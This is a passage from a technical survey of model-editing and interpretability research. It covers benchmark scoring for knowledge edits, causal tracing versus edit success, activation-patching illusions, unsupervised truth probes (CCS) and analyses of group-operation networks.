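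Their main results don't show how an unedited model handles the same prompts. If the unedited model completes "is not" with "French", the answer it gives without the negation, part of the failure comes from how the model handles negation, not from the edit.

In a second test, they asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen 2.5 7B, success on CounterFact was 93.4% when the model had to complete the statement but 37.3% when it had to judge it. The right answer was always "true", so a model that said "true" every time would get a perfect score. That may be why another editor, EMMET, scored 38.2% on completing MQuAKE's statements but 74.1% on judging them.

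Liu and colleagues criticize the benchmarks for having no negative examples, meaning questions for which the new answer would be wrong. Singh tested a version of this complaint with an editor that stores new facts outside the model and must decide when to use them. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, Singh tried every action the editor could take, including ignoring the edit. Choosing the best action for each question gave an accuracy of 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule that always used the edit. Ignoring the edit was never the only action that gave the right answer. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half of a sample, choosing the best action for each question could raise accuracy by up to 4.2 points.

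CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects test whether an editor leaves the model alone when it should, so Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks can't test this is too broad. The conclusion does apply to the questions used to measure efficacy.

### What counts as unchanged

Most of the same researchers then turned to specificity. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama 3 8B 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to check for damage. Its answers agreed with the dataset's on only 33% of them. Even on those, it produced the exact expected wording 0.5% of the time, because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. On the other 67%, it never produced the expected answer but still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier words of the expected answer, so that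 "Massachusetts" makes "Institute of Technology" easy to predict.

A score like this can't show whether an edit preserved the model's knowledge, because it mostly measures something else. To test how much that matters, they ran MEMIT on CounterFact with different values of $\lambda$, the setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge:

| $\lambda$ | True answer more probable than new one (%) | Exact answer (%) | Same most likely next token as before (%) |
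|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 89.3 | 21.3 | 100.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 23.4 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 74.1 |

CounterFact's standard score fell by only 2.6 points, while the share of prompts with the same most likely next token fell by 21. The exact-answer score was higher after every edit than before any editing, so it can't be measuring damage.

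The last column is the simplest of the replacements that Liu and colleagues propose. These need no correct answer, because they compare the model with itself before and after the edit. One is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, and another is the overlap between the $k$ most likely tokens before the edit, $S_k$, and after it, $S_k'$:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k'|}{k}$$

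If three of the five most likely tokens are the same after the edit, the top-5 overlap is 60%.

Two editors can rank differently depending on the measure. On zsRE, an editor called PMET had a higher exact-answer score than MEMIT, at 9.9% against 5.1%. But PMET preserved the most likely next token on only 13.1% of the prompts, while MEMIT preserved it on 46.0%.

De Cao and colleagues were already comparing edited models with their earlier versions in 2021, by counting how often the answers stayed the same. The new measures are finer, but they cover only the first token after the prompt and treat all changes alike. A switch from "Seattle" to "the" lowers the overlap even if the model goes on to write "the city of Seattle".

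Liu and colleagues also judge the measures partly by whether they follow $\lambda$, though they acknowledge that $\lambda$ doesn't determine how much knowledge survives. By this test, CounterFact's standard score is better than their summary implies. It barely changes, but it ranks the settings nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

### A new answer beside the old one

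Gu and colleagues asked whether an edit replaces the old knowledge or only changes what the model outputs when prompted. They edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B, then had it choose between its old answer and the new one, in some versions with a third option for "uncertain". They call it surface compliance when a model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it.

| Editor | New answer with teacher forcing (%) | New answer in its own words (%) | Chooses new answer (%) |
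|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit often wrote the new answer but chose it only slightly more often than the unedited model did. AlphaEdit largely avoided this problem, so it is less "pervasive" than Gu and colleagues suggest. They tested only three editors and left out those that keep edits in a separate memory.

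The new answers were also easy to override. When the prompt contained a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model (14.0%). Gu and colleagues also edited in a false answer to each question and then restored the right one. AlphaEdit's score for the right answer fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the restoration.

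A multiple-choice question still tests behaviour, so it can't show what the weights store. It also shows the model its old answer, which may bring that answer back. In a separate check, the unedited model chose the new answer between 38% and 51% of the time on average, depending on the order of the options and whether "uncertain" was one of them. The small differences between the unedited model and the two weaker editors could therefore be due to the format, but AlphaEdit's lead is too large for that.

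### What should an edited model believe?

All of these tests assume that somebody knows what the edited model should say. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Philosophers call the problem belief revision. When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent should give up the ones that explain and inform the least, but philosophers have not agreed on how to identify them.

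One of their examples is an edit that puts the Space Needle in London. The editor receives only the prompt and the new answer, without a source or context, so it is unclear whether the tower was moved to London or was always there. That determines whether old photographs of Seattle should show it. Another example is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could then both be American or both be Canadian, and someone has to choose before a benchmark can score an answer about Obama's nationality.

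Some consequences of an edit are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts could disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts. If it does, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes.

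The objection hardly affects efficacy or generalization, since a reworded question about the tower's city has the same answer. It matters for ripple effects, where a benchmark has to specify which other answers should change. Even when logic determines those changes, someone has to write the rules, a task that *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes as laborious and hard to do at scale.

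Hase and colleagues therefore built a small world in which they could calculate the right beliefs. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about people and things, in which some facts made others more likely, and trained a small transformer on them. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same statements to serve as the ideal reasoner. If where someone studied affects their likely job, the ideal probability of a job is

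$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_u p(\text{job} \mid \text{studied at } u)\; p(\text{studied at } u)$$

When an edit changes a person's university, an ideal reasoner moves most of the probability to the new university, so the person's most likely job becomes the one most common among its graduates. In one case, this changed a woman's most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited language model gave the new university but still gave Hollywood producer as her job.

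When an edit changed the ideal answer to a related question, the edited model got that question right 1% of the time, although it was always right about the edited statement. The experiment used one editor, a form of LoRA fine-tuning, on a model with only 83 million weights. The model had assigned inconsistent probabilities to statements and their negations before any edit, so poor editing can't fully explain the errors.

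Despite their criticisms, Hase and colleagues consider editing necessary. Someone repairing a chatbot can decide case by case what it should say, without a theory of rational belief. Hase and colleagues also pointed out that almost all tests turned true answers into false ones, although earlier work had found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. QAEdit addresses this complaint by testing corrections.

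### Newer methods and stricter tests

Huang and colleagues responded with an editor that plans the changes to related facts together with the protection of other facts, and skips an edit if the plan looks likely to fail. They report improvements of at least 7% on RippleEdits both in updating related facts and in preserving others. But changing the weights may not be the best approach. In Singh's tests on RippleEdits, retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 39.6% on GPT-J and 43.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B, higher than any editor in the comparison.

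Pohl and colleagues wanted researchers to pay more attention to the choice of score. They ran four editors on 2,048 CounterFact records and scored the results in three ways. These are the percentages for GPT-J:

| Score | All new facts in the prompt | Retrieved facts in the prompt | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more probable than the alternative | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 |
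| Share of tokens predicted | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Answer appears in generated text | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 |

MEMIT comes first, last and third. Its best result is on CounterFact's own rule, which the team behind MEMIT also used.

Pohl and colleagues consider generated text the most valid basis for a score, but searching it for the right words can produce false matches. In one test of where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, and its output counted as a match because it later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. Such false matches became more common in longer outputs.

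A language model can act as judge instead, if it is good enough. On 200 outputs, Qwen 2.5 32B agreed with human ratings 90–96% of the time, compared with 88–92% for word matching, depending on the dataset. Mistral 7B agreed only 63–76% of the time.

Several papers from 2026 use stricter tests. *CrispEdit* follows the protocol of Yang and colleagues for all but one set of results. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* uses the model's own generated answers as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues as the reason. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* uses a language model to grade full answers from 0 to 5.

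These examples can't show how common the practice has become, and researchers still use the older scores. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports reliability above 99% for several editors on CounterFact. Jeong and colleagues still score their main comparison with teacher forcing.

Gu and colleagues timed different ways of evaluating edits. Teacher forcing took 0.05 minutes, letting the model write its own answer took 1.82 minutes, and having a language model judge the answers would have taken 651 minutes if the requests had run one at a time. A judge is slow enough to use sparingly, but letting the model write its own answer takes less than two minutes, so saving time is hardly a reason to keep teacher forcing.

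## Whether locating a fact helps to change it

Probing, patching and editing all produce evidence about where a model keeps a fact, and researchers have often combined that evidence in one argument:

1. A method such as patching or probing picks out a place in the model.
2. Editing that place changes the fact.
3. Therefore the model stores the fact there.

The conclusion follows only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere, or at least worked less well. Hase and colleagues' 2023 paper lists many localization studies in which researchers checked their results by editing the place they had found. Such a check doesn't show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the change has to happen there, or that no other place would be better.

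### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing for the first step. It is a form of activation patching that damages the prompt instead of swapping in a different one, and it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Space Needle prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space", "Need" and "le", so that the model loses track of which landmark the prompt names.
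3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved activations.

The tracing effect is the amount by which the restored activation raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activation restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-J, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so an activation that fully restored the answer would have an effect of 0.922. Researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once.

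Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed, based on these results, that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

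Tracing measures activations, though, and a model stores facts in its weights. The activation at "le" in layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it could bring back "Seattle" even if layer 15's own weights contributed nothing. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by preventing the MLPs from responding to the restored activation. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had no effect, which suggests that those activations need the MLPs above them to bring back "Seattle".

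The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, tracing identified layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for anyone who uses tracing to choose the single layer that ROME edits.

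### Do stronger traces mean better edits?

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing located many of them outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the rewrite score, the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

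If facts were easiest to change where tracing finds them, the two numbers should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variance in edit success they could predict:

| Predictor | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Choice of layer | 94.7 |
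| Both | 94.8 |

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this by only about 0.1 percentage points. But the average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. The high scores make the 0.1 less striking, but they do more to weaken the original argument, because if edits work at nearly every layer, their success can't show which one stores the fact.

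Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other goals. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which should continue with "Spain":

| Goal | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Makes the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Makes it give the answer it gave in the noisy run |
| Fact erasure | Makes "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Makes "Spain" more likely |
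| Fact forcing | Makes it answer "Spain" even with noise added to the university's name |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it uses the same noisy input as tracing. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Tracing's failure to help with erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone remove it.

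Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of its middle MLP layers. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit to one layer could override information from another. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact. Their experiments covered two models with at most 6 billion weights and short factual prompts.

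*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that reached the same conclusion on more models, and it chooses which layers to edit by their gradients rather than by tracing. Other researchers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, adds up the layers' tracing effects to select which layers MEMIT edits.

That may be partly justified. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and edit success correlated at 0.98 across the layers of one model, LLaDA, and at 0.33 across those of another, Dream. These correlations are across layers, while the −0.13 is across facts at a single layer. Tracing could therefore help to find a good range of layers to edit in a model, without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

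### Edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 ICLR conference blog post, tested the missing premise by making equally strong edits in random places. It used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

The post started from an earlier method called ITI, which trains a probe on each head to separate truthful from untruthful answers and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, ITI shifts each selected head's output in the direction that separates the two kinds of answer. The post scored the results by multiplying ratings for truthfulness and informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer.

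The heads chosen by probing did much better than 16 random ones when both were given ITI's own edits (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This is weaker evidence than it looks that the probes had found where the model represents truthfulness, because ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edits. If a head's activations barely separate truthful and untruthful answers, ITI will calculate a poor edit for it, even if a better edit to that head would have worked.

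The post therefore replaced ITI's edits with small changes, restricted to the chosen heads and trained to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones. This worked about as well at the 16 probed heads as training the output weights of all the heads, and it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so the post also reports tests of 24 random heads, one at a time. Five were as effective as the full set of sixteen and the other 19 did worse, so location made some difference. But none of the five had high probe accuracy, so the probes hadn't identified the heads that worked.

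The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities a model gives to prewritten answers. A model can give the truthful answer the highest probability and still write something false when it answers freely. The post suggests that the probed heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it says, but does not treat the small difference as firm evidence.

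The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, and truthfulness may be more spread out than a fact about a tower, so the result can't show that location never matters. It does show that even a very successful edit at a single head isn't enough to establish that the behaviour is located there.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation. They studied a finer version of activation patching that changes an activation along one direction and leaves the rest alone. Their simplest example is a network that takes in a number $x$, computes three hidden values and outputs $x$ again:

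$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value can't affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero. The third carries the number to the output. Running the network on 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we patch the third value from the run on 5 into the run on 1, the output changes to 5.

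Patching along the direction that combines the first two values equally makes their sum match the other run (5) and keeps their difference at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The hidden values are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly without changing the value that carries the number. It uses a difference that has no effect on the network's normal output to activate a route that is otherwise inactive.

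Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model has to finish a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They trained two directions to make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other was in the full activation after layer 8. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name.

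| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP (%) | Full activation after layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Everything at that place | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the output matrix turns into zero. Most of the effect depended on it, and patching the whole MLP had slightly the opposite effect. The other direction passed both checks. (For the full activation, the researchers had to approximate the disconnected part as whatever the name mover heads don't read.)

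Makelov and colleagues then connected this to ROME. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME could therefore build a new route to "Paris" in a layer that had no part in producing "Seattle", which would explain why it works at so many layers. They object only to treating ROME's success as evidence of where the old fact was, not to using ROME as an editor.

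In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later parts of a network ignore, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the small network, they removed the disconnected part from the direction of the third value, which everyone agrees carries the number. The patch then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction failed the test.

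That figure comes from leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, brings the output back to 5. But the suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling both directions fall short, at 1.8 and 2.6, so the test can't distinguish them in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial there, since describing the hidden values in rotated coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. Their case for real models relies on treating attention heads and MLPs as meaningful units.

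Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes almost half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

Another criticism is that Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training might simply have found a direction that makes the model output the second fact's answer. This is a fair objection to that experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, which used ROME's own edits.

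Both teams could change the model's answer in at least 70% of cases by patching a direction in the full activation after layer 8, but in only about 4% by patching one in the MLP. They disagree about what a successful patch means when it relies on variation that the network normally ignores. Wu and colleagues think such a patch reveals something about the network's causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues think it has probably created the structure it appears to reveal.

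### Locating the lookup instead of the output

The best evidence that localization can help comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing, which ranks components by their effect on the output, wrongly favours those that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing these components may block one way of retrieving the fact but leave others open. They therefore looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, a step they call fact lookup.

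One dataset listed 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The researchers trained probes to predict each athlete's sport at every layer and selected the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Probing wouldn't work for CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, so they used patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

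They fine-tuned only the selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, keeping the number of trainable weights the same for lookup, tracing and random selections. For comparison, they also trained the whole model. Then they made the tests harder than a reworded prompt:

- In the multiple-choice test, they asked about the edited fact in a new format. When they had edited individual athletes, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful extent, beating the other methods by more than 40%.
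- In the relearning test, they retrained the edited model on the original answers for half of the athletes and asked about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.
- They also probed the edited models for the old answers. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Lookup edits left the least of it.

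The probe result is partly circular for the sports data, because the researchers had also used probes to choose which layers to edit. The first two tests don't have this problem. The advantage also varied. When they edited every athlete in a sport at once, most methods did about equally well, and relearning was informative only for edits to individual athletes.

Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, though they present them as a more nuanced answer. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing effect for a fact predicts how strongly an edit will change the answer to the same prompt. Guo and colleagues asked whether edits to a class of components survive new formats and retraining, and they too found that edits guided by tracing were often no better than training the whole model. The difference they found couldn't have shown up in scores on the first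 prompt, because those were near their maximum at almost every layer.

In Guo and colleagues' sports experiment, a measure from probing helped with the goal of model editing, since probes picked layers where edits lasted. The probes in the truthfulness experiment didn't pick better heads, possibly because ITI uses the heads where probe accuracy is highest. Guo and colleagues looked instead for the layers where accuracy rises, which suggests that something has just added the information.

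Some newer results also favour localization over random choice. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used causal methods to find the modules behind a model's hazardous knowledge and compared them with random sets of the same size. Intervening on a few selected modules generally reduced the model's test accuracy much more than intervening on the same number of random ones. The gap often narrowed as the sets grew, since a large random set is likely to include some of the relevant modules. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localization works better for factual knowledge than for other abilities because factual knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, whose role shifts less during further training.

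### Facts placed in known weights

All of these studies lack ground truth about where the model stored the fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) supplied that ground truth by controlling where a model learns. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and training on that group's details could change only those weights.

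They then ran unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, and measured whether the changes fell on the right weights. A score of 1 means perfect separation between the right weights and the others, and 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method still removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well.

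To test whether the addresses were really gone, the researchers trained the models to answer questions about other people and then asked for the addresses. The model whose changes had been confined to the right weights recovered the fewest, but for details made up of numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant to recovery.

Methods that pick whole layers or modules could hardly avoid low scores, because the right weights were scattered evenly across the network. But these methods did no better when the researchers counted only the weights inside the modules each method had picked. Ordinary models may not scatter facts this way, and nobody has a list of the right weights for them. The experiment supports the idea that precise localization would help, but it doesn't provide a way to achieve it.

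In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a case where knowing a fact's location didn't help to change it. They placed 36 invented facts in either a model's original weights or a small set of added LoRA weights. Their localization score distinguished the two locations almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale. Yet changing the weights that held the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36 facts. Changing the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored.

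These results don't necessarily conflict. Qian and colleagues measured how much the model had forgotten immediately after unlearning, and subtracted the damage to other knowledge. In *LACUNA*, the clearest advantage of targeting the right weights was that forgotten details were harder to recover later. Location may matter little for changing an answer but more for making sure the old one is gone.

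### What the scores say about the Space Needle

If probe accuracy at the token "le" rises sharply at one layer, something in that layer may be adding "Seattle". Causal tracing can show that restoring the activation there brings the answer back, but neither method identifies the weights that add the city.

A high edit score shows only that changing certain weights is enough to make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". To argue that those weights had stored the old answer, a researcher would have to show that equally well-optimised edits to other weights do worse, and test whether "Seattle" returns when the question is asked in a new format or after the model is retrained.

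## Results that changed when they were rerun

Suppose a probe predicts a landmark's city from an activation with high accuracy. Other researchers can rerun that experiment in four ways:

1. They can run the same code again, to see whether it produces the published numbers.
2. They can write a new implementation. If its numbers differ, the old ones depended on something in the code that the paper didn't describe.
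3. They can keep the method and change the data or the random seed, which sets a network's random starting values.
4. They can give a new reading of the same result. For example, they might accept the accuracy but argue that the probe recognizes the language of a landmark's name and guesses the city from that.

Reinterpreting a result can change only what people take its score to mean, while the other kinds of rerun can also change the score. The best-known cases from probing and mechanistic interpretability overturned the interpretations but left most of the scores unchanged. The best-known case from model editing was caused by a bug in the code.

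### One neuron with several meanings

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to run many sentences through the model and look for what the ones that activate it most have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about what particular songs meant. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

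The researchers' pilot experiments on a single dataset had suggested clear meanings for many neurons, but many of these meanings disappeared on a second dataset. To measure the problem, they took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random or contained the most activating sentences.

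| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80 |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 |

A random direction, which mixes all the neurons arbitrarily, looked as meaningful as a single neuron. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster that is furthest out differs between datasets.

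Some neurons did track the same thing in all four datasets. The researchers paired neurons with common words and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The mistake was to treat a pattern from one dataset as the neuron's general meaning. The measured activations and the patterns within each dataset were correct.

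*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron descriptions may avoid the illusion, because it studies neurons that predict particular words and draws its examples from varied text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

### Searching activations for the truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. An ordinary probe needs correct labels, which people can supply only for questions they can already answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs none. It turns a question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a linear probe to give each a probability of being true. If these are $p^+$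 and $p^-$, the loss for one question is

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly to 83.8%.

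Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, began with the reasoning behind the loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

No probe can achieve a lower loss, so a low loss can't show that a probe has found the truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that the probe could be linear, so the paper also reports experiments.

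A later test of CCS used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. With ordinary prompts, CCS separated positive from negative reviews well, as Burns and colleagues had found. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

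In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random seed, gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly gave the right answer.

The original accuracy therefore held up on ordinary prompts, but it wasn't good evidence that CCS had found knowledge stored in the model. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the right answers were still in the activations. CCS, which uses no labels, tended to find whatever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to know exactly what their probes found. The probe that seemed to follow Alice's opinion may only have detected whether the prompt repeated the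 same word, "positive" or "negative".

Scott Emmons had already raised a related doubt without running any experiments. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he pointed out that in the original results, taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most was 97–98% as effective as CCS, so the consistency conditions, which were supposed to single out the truth, had contributed very little. A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), accepts that the most prominent difference left after normalization may not be knowledge.

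### Three accounts of the same small networks

The dispute over group operations that Barez and colleagues describe began with *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, each called a permutation. Carrying out one permutation after another always gives a permutation, so the network receives $a$ and $b$ and has to output the combined permutation $ab$.

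Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up the diagonal entries of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The total is largest when $c = ab$.

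Scores calculated this way from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the main network's output, and removing the rest of the output did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained their own networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 5 first. In their example, a neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to one that depends on $b$. The two numbers cancel (4 and −4, say) only when the combined permutation puts item 5 first. Twenty-five such neurons, one for each pairing of an item with a place, would be enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

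Most of the earlier evidence also fits the coset account. Counting the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share gives scores that correlate with those from the matrices. But Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, which records whether a permutation is odd or even. They also replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. The coset account explains this result, but the matrix account doesn't.

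In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had observed real features of the networks. The matrices only rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, which also makes the neurons follow cosets. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors.

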